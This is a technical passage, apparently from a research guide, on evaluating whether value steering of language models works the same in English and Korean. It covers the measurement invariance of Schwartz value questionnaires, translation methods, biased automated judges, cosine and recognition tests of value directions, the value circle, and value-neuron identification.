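The older 21-item version, which the European Social Survey uses, has a weaker record. Davidov and colleagues could compare averages only within subsets of their 20 countries, and they had to merge neighbouring values until seven remained. One reason is that most values in this version have only two items, the minimum for partial invariance, so a single bad item is enough to rule out a comparison. Cieciuch and Davidov (2012), in *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21*,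 gave 602 Germans and 602 Poles a 40-item version. Nine of the ten values reached partial scalar invariance with all 40 items, and seven did with the 21-item subset. Even the longer version had weak items. Cieciuch and Davidov dropped one on the importance of forgiving because it was so loosely related to benevolence in Poland, with a standardised loading of 0.27.

The ranking of the value families also depends on the questionnaire version and the countries sampled. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (2018), by Cieciuch, Davidov, Algesheimer and Schmidt, used the 21-item version with 274,447 respondents from 15 countries. Self-enhancement and openness to change passed in almost all of the six survey rounds, while self-transcendence and conservation passed only in some countries. This nearly reverses the order found in the 49 groups, so an evaluator should check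 the results for the languages being tested instead of relying on a general ranking. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's Korean sample of 271 people, the self-transcendence model fitted acceptably but the openness model did not. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025), by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, used a much larger sample of 9,590 people and found that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently.

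On this evidence, caring is a sensible value for comparing English and Korean, but it has two drawbacks. First, people in the typical group of the 49 rated it above every other value, and a model that does the same may score too close to the top of the scale for steering to raise the score much. Second, its opposites on the circle, achievement and power, belong to the family that Schwartz and Cieciuch measured least well. If steering towards caring lowers achievement in English but not in Korean, the achievement items may well be the cause.

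### Translating the material

An evaluator may not need a new translation of the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch have put versions in 47 languages online, and *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* collects the authorised versions of the older questionnaires as well. The evaluator will usually have to translate the dilemmas, instructions and texts used to find a value direction, and the translation method should depend on how much each sentence affects the result.

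Machine translation is the cheapest method. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's translation service to translate 21 psychological questionnaires (777 questions) into seven languages, and two researchers checked a sample. Six models answered the questionnaires. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in another language differed from the English ones by 5 to 20.2 per cent of the maximum. The largest gap was in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love. Xie and colleagues attribute such gaps to the cultures behind the training text. That is plausible for this subscale, but more devout wording in the Arabic translation could produce the same gap, and checking a sample of the questions does not rule that out.

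In back-translation, one person translates the item and another translates it back, so that someone who knows only the original language can compare the result with the original. Schwartz reviewed both texts for each version of his questionnaire and returned them with comments until he was satisfied. The method's weakness is that it favours literal translation. One item describes a man who cares for the well-being of people he is close to. In a language where the usual word for "close" refers to distance, a literal translation would describe a man who cares for his neighbours, but the word would be translated back as "close" and the item would pass the check.

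Large surveys now prefer to have a team review translations. In the European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation*, at least two translators work independently, go over their drafts together with a reviewer, and pass the result to an adjudicator before a pretest. Guidelines from the University of Michigan add another round of revision after the pretest. Notes for translators also help. The documentation of the 21-item scale at GESIS, a German social science institute, explains that "care for" means "look after". For a steering test, researchers could run a small pretest by asking five or six Korean speakers to explain in their own words what the person in each item wants.

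Good translation does not guarantee equal intercepts, as the 49 groups show, but it probably does matter. In *How Harmful are Survey Translations?*, Davidov and De Beuckelaer (2010) found that the 21-item scale was more equivalent among cultures that share a language than among cultures that do not. Translation is only one possible explanation, since countries with a common language often have other things in common too.

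Moral content in longer texts seems to survive machine translation quite well. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet to translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish for roughly 200 dollars. Trained annotators had already labelled the English posts for five moral themes, such as care and authority. Skórski trained a classifier on each language and measured how often each classifier ranked a post with a given theme above one without. On the Reddit posts, the figure for care fell from 0.850 in English to 0.843 in Polish, and for authority from 0.801 to 0.785. Skórski attributes the larger loss on authority to differences in how Poles express it, but the Polish posts kept their English labels, so no Polish reader has tested that explanation.

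This measure depends only on the order of the posts, so the score would be the same if every Polish post had sounded half as caring. The result therefore shows that a theme remains detectable, but not that its strength is unchanged. The strength did change in some of Skórski's examples, including a neutral English phrase about sleeping with someone that became noticeably coarser in Polish.

Machine translation is good enough for the thousands of texts a researcher uses to compute a value direction, because occasional errors largely average out. It is much riskier for a questionnaire with three items per value, where one poor translation affects a third of that value's score.

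### When a single item behaves differently

An item shows differential item functioning if people from two groups answer it differently even though they hold a value equally strongly. Such an item does not meet Meredith's definition, but the rest of the questionnaire may still meet it.

In the eight-country data, the item "Being creative is important to him" measures self-direction, and its intercept in Finland and Poland was further from those of the other countries than the approximate method allows. As an example with invented numbers, if a New Zealander and a Pole value self-direction equally, both might average 4.5 on each of the two other items. But on the creativity item the New Zealander averages 4.5 and the Pole 4.0, perhaps because the Polish wording suggests artistic talent. The Pole's total is then 13.0 and the New Zealander's 13.5, even though they value self-direction equally.

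If a model answers in both languages with those intercepts and steering raises every item by 0.6, the creativity item goes from 4.5 to 5.1 in English and from 4.0 to 4.6 in Polish. Because the change is the same, the difference in intercepts doesn't distort a comparison of steering slopes, but it does distort a comparison of baselines. It also matters if any score of at least 5 counts as endorsing the value, because only the English answer would qualify. If the Polish item had a lower loading instead of a lower intercept, it might rise by only 0.4, and the slope itself would be misleading.

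Loadings may be the less reliable part of a translated test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 language models two translated benchmarks, one of school mathematics in 11 languages and one of general knowledge in seven. Item response theory is the counterpart of factor analysis for answers that are right or wrong. In the version most relevant here,

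log-odds of a correct answer = a (θ − b)

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates able models from weak ones. Difficulty does the work of an intercept, with the sign reversed, and discrimination does the work of a loading. On the mathematics benchmark, the difficulties in two languages had an average correlation of about 0.48. For discrimination the figure was about 0.10. Estimates from two halves of the set of models agreed well within each language, so noise is not a sufficient explanation.

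This is a warning for value steering, because comparing slopes relies on the loadings. The analogy is limited, though. Unlike a sum, a value item has no correct answer. Dhar and colleagues also compared many models of different ability, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, while an evaluator of steering changes one model gradually.

They also looked for individual items that had become easier or harder in translation. To separate these shifts from the general difficulty of a language, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 in English and 1.8 in Swahili, and the anchors are on average 0.7 harder in Swahili. The item's own shift is then 1.1. With a discrimination of 1, that shift would reduce a 50 per cent chance of a correct answer to 25 per cent, on top of the general effect of Swahili. By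 this method, 48 per cent of the mathematics items and 32 per cent of the knowledge items differed significantly from English, and in Swahili the figure for knowledge items was 69 per cent. The method would not detect a translation fault that made most items harder by the same amount, because the fault would also affect the anchors.

An evaluator can screen value items in a similar way before any steering. Scores on every caring item should rise as written instructions get stronger, for example from caring a little about one's friends to caring a great deal. If four items rise 70 to 75 per cent as much in Korean as in English and a fifth rises only 20 per cent as much, the fifth needs a new translation. Using the steering direction for this screening would be circular, as it is when choosing anchor items.

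### Questionnaire, forced choice or free text

A questionnaire is the easiest format to score and the only one here with a long record of use with people, but some of its details are easy to lose in translation. The revised version offers two degrees of dissimilarity and four of similarity, because most people regard values as good things and need finer distinctions at that end. Respondents rate how much the person described is like them, not how much they are like that person, because the second comparison draws attention to their self-image. People receive a version that matches their gender. A model has no gender, so an evaluator should run both versions in languages that distinguish "he" from "she", or the English test may describe men and the Polish one women.

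When Xie and colleagues gave six models from 2023 to 2025 the questionnaires without any added instructions, on average only 70 per cent of the answers were valid, ranging from 50 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87 per cent for Gemini 2.0. The rest were refusals or remarks about being an AI. For each comparison between languages, the researchers kept only items with a valid answer in both. This is a good rule for steering too, but steering can change which items a model answers, so an item should count only if the model answers it in both languages at every steering strength. The evaluator should report how many items this removes.

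In a forced-choice test, the model picks one of two options, such as helping a friend move house or finishing a project that will impress the boss. Prompted directions make a model more obedient, but a general tendency to agree raises both options and so cancels out. However, the test measures only the difference between two values. A Korean model may choose the friend more often because caring has risen or because achievement has fallen. The order and labels of the options can also affect the choice, so each pair should appear in both orders with the labels swapped.

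Percentages from forced choices can also mislead. If the model chooses the friend 50 per cent of the time in English and steering adds 1 to the log-odds, the share rises to 73 per cent. If it chooses the friend 90 per cent of the time in Korean, the same addition raises the share only to 96 per cent. The share rises by 23 points in English and 6 in Korean, although the effect on the log-odds is the same. The evaluator should compare the log-odds, or use pairs of options where the unsteered model picks each option about half the time in both languages.

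Free text is closest to how people use a model, and a rise in the steered value there is harder to dismiss as a habit of answering questionnaires. Han and colleagues' Korean results differed between the questionnaire and free-form answers, so it is reasonable to use both free text and at least one closed format, with both written from the same list of situations. Free text is harder to use because a person, or more often another model, has to score it.

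### Judges that score languages unequally

An automated judge is a second measuring instrument, with its own intercept and loading in each language. Let B be the benevolence that an answer actually expresses. In language g the judge gives it the score

score = c(g) + s(g) B

where c is the judge's leniency and s its sensitivity. If one unit of steering raises B by γ, the evaluator observes a slope of s(g) γ, so a less sensitive judge imitates weaker steering just as a less sensitive item does. Suppose answers in both languages improve from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. A judge with a sensitivity of 1.0 in English and 0.7 in Korean might report a rise from 4 to 6 in English and from 4 to 5.4 in Korean.

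A difference in leniency alone does not affect the slope if the judge gives graded scores, but it does if the judge answers yes or no. Suppose the benevolence of a model's answers follows a normal distribution, and steering moves the whole distribution up by half a standard deviation in both English and Korean. In English, the judge counts any answer above the unsteered average as benevolent, so the share of benevolent answers rises from 50 to 69 per cent. In Korean, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the share rises from 7 to 16 per cent. The effect appears half as large in Korean, even though steering had the same effect in both languages and the judge is equally sensitive in both.

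Judges can differ greatly in leniency. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which of Schwartz's ten values were present in short statements of the moral of a story. For 588 morals written by people, GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9 per cent and Gemini found none in 4.8 per cent. The two models agreed on 85 per cent of the individual yes-or-no decisions and ranked the values by frequency in much the same order, so Wu and Piper suspect that they mainly apply different thresholds. This comparison between two judges does not show that either one treats languages unequally. But if one judge's threshold differed between English and Korean by a similar amount, it could easily hide a real difference in steering or create a false one.

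The evaluator can check the judge directly by giving it answers already known to match in benevolence. The evaluator takes English answers written at several steering strengths, has people translate them into Korean, and has the judge score both sets. Both sets come from the same steering, so a smaller slope on the Korean set must come from the judge or the translators. If the judge's slope is 70 per cent of its English slope on both the translations and the model's own Korean answers, the results give no evidence that steering is weaker in Korean.

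Translating the Korean answers into English and judging all the answers in English is simpler, but the translator can then distort the scores. A translation that makes Korean answers coarser, as happened to some of Skórski's Polish posts, would lower their benevolence scores. Human ratings of a subset of answers are the best reference, provided the raters do not know which answers were steered. Korean and English raters may use a ten-point scale differently, so at least some raters should be bilingual and score both languages.

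### Material that fits the theory too well

Wu and Piper's study is a reason to be cautious about having a model write the test situations as well as score them. The researchers took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each version and wrote down the moral of the story, and several models did the same.

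The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini fitted Schwartz's categories more often than the human ones. GPT-4o judged that 2.6 per cent of the model-written morals expressed none of the ten values, compared with 35.9 per cent of the human ones. Gemini's figures were 0.1 and 4.8 per cent. For a Korean story, GPT-4o wrote in Hungarian that selfless love and sacrifice matter more than survival, which is easy to classify as benevolence. A Dutch reader of a Korean story wrote that fate always finds you, which is hard to match to any of the ten values.

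The size of the gap depends on the judge. Part of it may also come from how Wu and Piper cleaned the data. They replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals for looking too much like a model's work, and those were the most likely to fit the categories. But this cannot explain most of the gap when GPT-4o is the judge. Even if every discarded moral had expressed one of the ten values, about 32 per cent of the human morals would still have expressed none.

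Situations written by a model will therefore fit the categories neatly, and an evaluator who builds a test from them may conclude that the categories cover what people care about. The models also mentioned common values such as security and benevolence more often than people did, and rarer ones such as power and hedonism less often. Most models varied less across languages than the human readers did, so Korean situations written by a model are likely to resemble the English ones. A test that uses them would make steering look more uniform across languages than it is on the questions Koreans actually ask.

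Asking native speakers whether they like the material will not reveal this. In Wu and Piper's survey, readers from the same 14 language groups preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, including those with morals from their own culture. It is more useful to have speakers write the situations themselves. Half can be written in Korean and half in English, then each half translated into the other language, so that neither language always has the awkward translated version. The scoring sheet should also include a "none of these values" category. If steering towards benevolence reduces use of that category in English but leaves it unchanged in Korean, the Korean answers may reflect something outside the ten values, and someone who reads Korean should look at them before anyone calculates a slope.

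## Checking that a value direction has the same structure in each language

An evaluator can test for configural invariance using matched examples in English and Korean. For steering, configural invariance means that the Korean examples give a direction for the same value as the English ones, and that this direction relates to the directions for other values in the same way. Without it, comparing the size of steering effects is pointless, because "benevolence" would refer to something different in each language.

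The evaluator extracts the value's direction separately in each language, using the same method, layer and number of examples. They then measure the angle between the two directions, check whether one language's direction can be used to detect the value in the other language's text, and compare the relations among values in the two languages.

### The angle between two directions

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, u and v:

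cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With the toy English direction (2, −1), a Korean direction of (1, −1) would give a cosine of 3 / (2.24 × 1.41) = 0.95, and (1, 1) would give 0.32. The cosine is also how far one unit of steering along the English direction moves the model along the Korean one. At a cosine of 0.6, the model moves 0.6 units along the Korean direction and 0.8 units at right angles to it. The movement at right angles may do nothing or change something else.

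A cosine of 0.6 between the value directions from two languages is hard to interpret without a reference. Even two sets of English examples give slightly different directions, because each set has its quirks. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore splits its patients into halves, extracts the same direction from each half, and compares other cosines with the agreement between the halves instead of with 1.

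An evaluator can estimate the noise in each language by computing the direction separately from two halves of the examples. If the two Korean directions have a cosine of 0.67, directions from two full sets would have a cosine of about 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80, since doubling the examples halves the variance of the noise. If the corresponding English cosine for full sets is 0.95, the observed cosine between the English and Korean directions would be only about √(0.95 × 0.80) = 0.87 even if the true directions were identical. An observed cosine of 0.60 would then correspond to a true cosine of about 0.60 / 0.87 = 0.69. This correction assumes that the noise in the two languages is independent. Translations share the quirks of their originals, so the English direction should come from one half of the examples and the Korean direction from translations of the other half.

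Small samples lower the reference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from small samples with one from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. It drew the small samples from those same 500 pairs, which raises the cosines. Under a simple noise model, if a direction from 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction from all 500, directions from two separate samples of 100 would have a cosine of only about 0.76 with each other.

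Noise does not explain every gap between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied a direction that marks a model's default assistant persona. Its cosine similarity with the English version ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two Swahili extractions matched each other much more closely than Swahili matched English, with a cosine of 0.886, and two English extractions had a cosine of 0.969.

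The evaluator also needs a lower reference, the cosine to expect between directions for different values, and it is well above zero. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 numbers usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, but value directions are much more similar. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared directions for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness. In three models with about seven billion parameters, the average cosine between different concepts was 0.49 to 0.56 within English and 0.44 to 0.54 between English and French. For the same concept in English and French, it was 0.92 to 0.95. The directions probably share a general contrast between good and bad, because the positive texts for every concept were the more acceptable ones. An English–Korean cosine of 0.5 for benevolence might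 reflect only that contrast.

A rough calculation can estimate how well what is specific to each concept carries over between languages. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part common to all the concepts and a part specific to its own concept, and that the specific parts of different concepts are unrelated. In Llama 2 7B, directions for different concepts have a cosine of 0.56 within English, so the specific part makes up the remaining 0.44 of the squared length. Between English and French, the cosine is 0.95 for the same concept and 0.54 for different ones, so the specific parts have a cosine of about (0.95 − 0.54) / 0.44 = 0.93. The same calculation gives about 0.82 for BLOOMZ. So more than a general sense of approval carries over to French, though French is an easy case. With many values, the evaluator can remove most of the common part by subtracting each language's average direction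 over all the values.

Cosines from different studies are hard to compare. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that sentiment directions from single languages, including Javanese, have cosines of 0.94 to 0.997 with a direction pooled over several languages. For a similar contrast between good and bad feelings, *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports cosines of 0.47 between English and Spanish and 0.16 between English and French. A pooled direction includes each language's contribution, which raises the cosine. If the directions for five languages had cosines of 0.5 with one another, each would still have a cosine of 0.77 with their average. The lower figures come from a method that uses nine short stories, so much of the disagreement could be noise.

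Even when measured well, cosine similarity can overstate how closely a value direction matches across languages. It ignores magnitude, so a Korean direction can be parallel to the English one but half as long. It can also be high partly because of differences unrelated to the value. If the examples that express the value are also shorter or more formal than the others, translation will usually preserve that difference, and both directions will include it.

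Two directions can have a low cosine and still measure nearly the same thing. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction for shared preferences to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.372, yet their scores for new answers correlated at 0.92 and they predicted people's choices equally well. This can happen when real text hardly varies along the dimensions where the directions differ. Those differences matter more for steering, which pushes the model along the whole vector, including parts that make no difference to scoring. Even so, cosine is only a moderate guide to whether steering will transfer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.38 between cosine and how well steering transferred, over 63 cases of transfer between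 text and images.

### Recognising the value in another language

A recognition test looks at what a direction does with text. Let r⁺ be the model's activation on a text that expresses the value and r⁻ its activation on a matched text that does not. The direction v gets the pair right if

v · (r⁺ − r⁻) > 0

and guessing would get half the pairs right. The evaluator applies the English direction to Korean pairs and compares its accuracy with that of the Korean direction.

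Xu, Dong and colleagues ran this test on commonsense morality, deontology (acting on one's duties), utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used Google Translate to translate English datasets for all seven into 15 other languages. Their three model families differ in training data. Llama 2's was about 90 per cent English, Qwen's was largely Chinese and English, and BLOOMZ's was more evenly mixed, with 30 per cent English.

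With each language's own direction, even the smallest models averaged at least 65 per cent accuracy in every language known to be in their training data. Accuracy varied widely between concepts, however. In Llama 2 7B, it was 97.5 per cent in English and 82.7 in Korean for deontology, but 77.3 and 69.8 for utilitarianism. In Tamil, which is not listed among the model's training languages, accuracy for utilitarianism fell to 52.5 per cent, which is close to chance, especially since each figure comes from the best-performing layer.

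A direction can pass the test for the wrong reason, as harmfulness shows. The same model reached 94 per cent on harmfulness in Chichewa, another language missing from the list, but the harmful and harmless texts were often about unrelated subjects, such as a request for hacking software and a question about customer segments. A direction that only separated computer crime from ordinary business would do well on such pairs. Using pairs on the same subject makes the test harder to pass by accident, and so does adding a control that uses the direction for a different value. If the English direction for power works as well on Korean texts about benevolence as the English direction for benevolence does, the test is measuring a general contrast rather than a particular value.

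Cosines between languages were highest in the middle layers and lower near the input and output, which fits the idea of a shared middle. Agreement also depended on training data. In BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least text (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) agreed least with the rest, although Tamil agreed closely with its relative Telugu, and Swahili with its relative Chichewa. In Llama 2, the other languages agreed better with one another than with English. Larger models recognised the concepts more accurately, but their directions did not become steadily more similar across languages. Anthropic's finding that a larger model shares more features between languages may therefore not hold for values.

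Transfer was mostly one-way in Llama 2 and Qwen, from the dominant languages to the others. The researchers counted a transfer as successful if the foreign direction was at least as accurate as the target language's own. This definition favours transfer into languages where the model does badly, because the standard there is low. In Llama 2 7B, transfer succeeded in about 55 per cent of cases when the source language had the higher initial accuracy and in 6 per cent when it had the lower. In BLOOMZ, the figures were about 68 and 33 per cent. The initial difference in accuracy therefore explains much of the one-way pattern, but higher accuracy in the source language did not guarantee success. The definition is also strict. An English direction that scores 84 per cent on Korean pairs counts as a failure if the Korean direction scores 85, though an evaluator would have good reason to think the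 two directions represent the same concept.

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found gains from steering towards figurative language in 23 of 24 averages over models and languages, but languages that supplied effective directions did not always respond well to steering. An evaluator should therefore test steering from English to Korean and from Korean to English separately.

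All of the text and labels in the 2024 study were originally in English. The fairness data, for example, treat a sentence about a mother cooking in the kitchen as a stereotype and one about her doing yardwork as its opposite. In Korean, the direction still separates the examples according to the English-language annotators' labels. Xu, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some cultures understand duty in terms of individual responsibility and others in terms of social obligation, and they leave such differences to later work. Their results show that models recognise translated content in many languages, but not that speakers of those languages would divide positive from negative examples in the same way.

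They also argue that translation errors should not change the overall pattern, since the errors affect all the languages. But machine translation is usually worse in languages with little available text, and the directions for these languages agreed least with the others. Some of that disagreement may come from Google Translate rather than the models.

### Comparing the relations among values

A general contrast between good and bad can be enough to pass both the angle and recognition tests. Schwartz's circle gives a more demanding test because the theory predicts that some values are opposites, whereas a general contrast would make them all look alike. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues ran this test in English with 26,428 examples covering the 19 values in Schwartz's revised theory, plus objectivity. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value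 and a neutral answer. Most of the questions and value-expressing answers come from arguments that people had already labelled with values. Language models wrote the neutral answers, and a manual check found 89 of 100 generated answers valid.

The researchers sampled 200 examples per value and extracted a direction for each. They subtracted the average of the 20 directions from every one, scaled the results to a length of 1 and calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs of values. For the theoretical prediction, they placed the values at equal steps of 18 degrees around the circle:

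predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps apart)

Neighbours such as caring and universal concern have a predicted similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart have 0, and opposites have −1. A rank correlation measures how well the order of the 190 observed similarities matches the order of the predicted ones. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The table gives results for seven steering methods on Qwen3.5-9B. The gain is the percentage-point increase in how often the base model chose the answer that expresses the target value.

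| Method | Source of the direction | Gain on target value | Match with circle, base model | Match with circle, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Contrast between sparse-autoencoder features | 10.0 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| CAA | Difference in means | 11.7 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | Difference in means, applied as a rotation | 9.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | Classifier trained on activations | 9.7 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
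| BiPO | Optimised on preferred answers | 8.9 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| OPT | Optimised on answer probabilities | 9.6 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| COLD-Steer | Approximates a training step on the answers | 5.5 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The four methods that use contrasts between activations all recover part of the circle. Without steering, the model's average activations on the positive answers have a correlation of 0.22 with it. The three methods that aim at a particular output have correlations that are not significantly different from zero, yet OPT raises the target value about as much as SphericalSteer or ODESteer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gains varied more, from 6 to 8 points for the output-based methods to 18 to 20 for three of the others. ODESteer is the fairer comparison there because its gain was similar to those of the output-based methods. It gained 6.6 points with a correlation of 0.31, while COLD-Steer gained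 7.5 with a correlation of −0.04.

The difference comes from how the methods find their directions. A contrast between activations depends on where the two kinds of text lie in the model's activation space. Optimisation can produce any direction that makes the model choose the right answer, and there may be many. In these data the neutral answers are slightly longer than the human ones, averaging 27 tokens against 22, so a direction that favoured shorter answers could raise the score for all 20 values without acting on any of them. A Korean translation would usually keep the difference in length, so the direction would appear to transfer. A rise in the target score therefore doesn't establish that steering has changed the intended construct, even when it occurs in both languages.

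When the researchers steered towards one value and tested the other 19, the activation-based methods tended to help neighbouring values and suppress opposing ones. On Llama, the output-based methods tended to do the reverse. Across 14 combinations of method and model, the match with the circle predicted the first pattern with a correlation of 0.84, and the gain on the target value predicted it with a correlation of 0.78. Fourteen cases are too few to establish that the match with the circle is the better predictor.

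A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, and some of it may come from the labels, because many arguments have more than one value label. If the same argument serves as an example of both caring and universal concern, the two directions will be similar for that reason alone. When the researchers gave priority to examples with a single label, which then made up about half the data, the correlation for SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample probably explains part of the drop. The difference between the two groups of methods remained.

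The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is also too low because it was calculated as if the 190 similarities were independent, when they all come from only 20 directions. It would be better to shuffle the names of the values many times and count how often a random arrangement fits the theory as well as the real one. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of test to compare a model's representation of emotions with human ratings, and found a significant match in 36 of 42 layers of one model and 17 of 32 layers of another.

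The drop after instruction tuning matters more in practice, since most people use instruction-tuned models. With the usual difference in means, the match with the circle falls from 0.46 to 0.24. If the English structure is this weak, a Korean result near zero may be hard to distinguish from it. The match is stronger in larger models, rising from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 base model in the study to 0.46 in the largest. An evaluator should first confirm that the structure is clear in English, and use a larger model or more examples if it isn't.

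### Repeating the test in each language

The evaluator then extracts all 20 directions from Korean examples and calculates a second set of 190 similarities. The most useful comparison is between the Korean and English sets, because both could have a correlation of 0.5 with the circle but depart from it in different ways. If they departed from it in the same way, that would be evidence against Schwartz's theory as a description of the model, but not against configural invariance.

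The baseline is again the match between two English sets built from separate examples. In the base Qwen model, a fresh sample of English examples changed the match for SAS from 0.51 to 0.45, so a Korean match of 0.45 would not be evidence of a difference between the languages.

Two languages can have the same relations among values even when their value directions differ. In a two-dimensional space, for example, the English directions might be (1, 0) for benevolence, (0.87, 0.5) for universalism and (−1, 0) for power. If the Korean directions are these rotated by 90 degrees, they are (0, 1), (−0.5, 0.87) and (0, −1). Within each language, benevolence has a cosine of 0.87 with universalism and −1 with power, so the structure is identical. But the English and Korean directions for benevolence are at right angles, so steering along the English one would not change benevolence in Korean.

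One check is to compute the cosine between each of the 20 English directions and each of the 20 Korean ones. For each English value, the most similar Korean direction should be the one for the same value, which would happen by chance only one time in 20. If the English benevolence direction is instead closest to Korean conformity, steering with it may make Korean answers more deferential rather than more caring.

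No published study appears to have repeated the value-circle test in each language separately. Han and colleagues also recovered the circle, but only from English directions. The closest work concerns emotions. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) grouped emotion words by how similarly models represent them. The groups differed between languages, but after the researchers removed the similarity that comes from words being in the same language, translations fell into the same group more often than by chance. If values behave the same way, their structure will probably match only partly across languages.

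Stereotypes may explain why a value direction's structure differs between languages. *PERSONA* (2026) found a cosine of 0.64 between the directions for "outgoing" and "careless" and suggests that it reflects associations in the training text. Korean text may contain different associations, so a difference in structure could reflect what people write about those who hold a value rather than what the value means to those who hold it. A matching structure may not show a shared meaning either, since translated stereotypes would also produce one.

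Xu, Xu and colleagues wrote their 14,400 dilemmas about Chinese Social Values in Chinese first, which avoids the usual bias towards English, but they used Schwartz's theory to choose the value that conflicts with the target in most of the dilemmas. A direction for friendliness extracted from these pairs would therefore include the opposite of whatever value the theory sets against friendliness. Some of Schwartz's circle of values would appear in every language because the examples were built from it. A fair test needs pairs with neutral alternatives, like those in *Steering Geometry*, and some of them should be written first in Korean and labelled by Korean readers.

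## Checking whether the same neurons carry a value in each language

Steering by neuron works across languages only if the neurons that carry a value in English also carry it in Korean. Matching value directions do not guarantee this, because many neurons contribute to a direction in the residual stream, and different sets of neurons can add up to the same direction. The obvious check is to find a value's neurons separately in each language and count how many appear on both lists. One study of English and Chinese came close to this, but such lists depend heavily on how researchers choose the neurons.

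### How researchers find and test value neurons

One method compares how often a neuron is active when the model expresses a value and when it expresses the opposite. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, used it in ValueLocate, a procedure they tested only in English. They had models answer questions about everyday dilemmas, once with a description of someone who holds the value and once with a description of someone who rejects it. For each neuron they calculated

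δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts that activate the neuron with the first description and p⁻ is the share with the second. A neuron that is active on 40 per cent of one set and 34 per cent of the other has a δ of 0.06, which is above their threshold of 0.03.

They then multiplied the activations of these neurons by 1 + δγ. With γ = 2, their usual setting, the neuron in the example becomes 12 per cent more active. They also set any positive activations of the opposite pole's neurons to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4 per cent of MLP neurons passed the threshold, and most of them were around layer 15 of 32. The value's score rose steadily as the number of these neurons they edited increased from 10 to 50, while editing the same number of random neurons made little difference. However, the descriptions tell the model which values to adopt, so some of these neurons may be involved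 in following instructions rather than in representing the value. Prompted directions have the same problem.

Another method selects neurons by what they add to the residual stream instead of when they are active. Han and colleagues selected the neurons whose output vectors point most strongly along a value direction, and found that amplifying such neurons raises value expression. This method is a poor guide to differences between languages because a neuron's output vector is the same whatever language the model is reading. If the English and Korean directions are parallel, the method will pick the same neurons for both, including any that are never active on Korean text.

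Researchers test the chosen neurons by amplifying or silencing them (setting their activations to zero). Silencing shows whether the model depends on the neurons, but other neurons may compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the silenced neurons are irrelevant. Both tests need a control with random neurons and should also measure values the researcher did not intend to change. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) calls unintended changes in those values "leakage" and measures them alongside the change in the target value.

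### Value neurons in English and Chinese

In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons behind the twelve Chinese Social Values in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Llama 3 and Mistral learned mainly from English text, while Qwen2.5 and InternLM3 are stronger in Chinese. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 6,000 dilemmas for each value, each with one option that upholds the value, one that violates it, and a rationale for the first option.

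For each value, the researchers measured the share of tokens on which a neuron was active. They rescaled the twelve shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

A neuron that is active only on text about justice has an entropy of 0. A neuron equally active on justice and the rule of law has an entropy of 0.69, and one equally active on all twelve values has an entropy of 2.48. The neurons with the lowest entropy count as value neurons, and one neuron can belong to several values.

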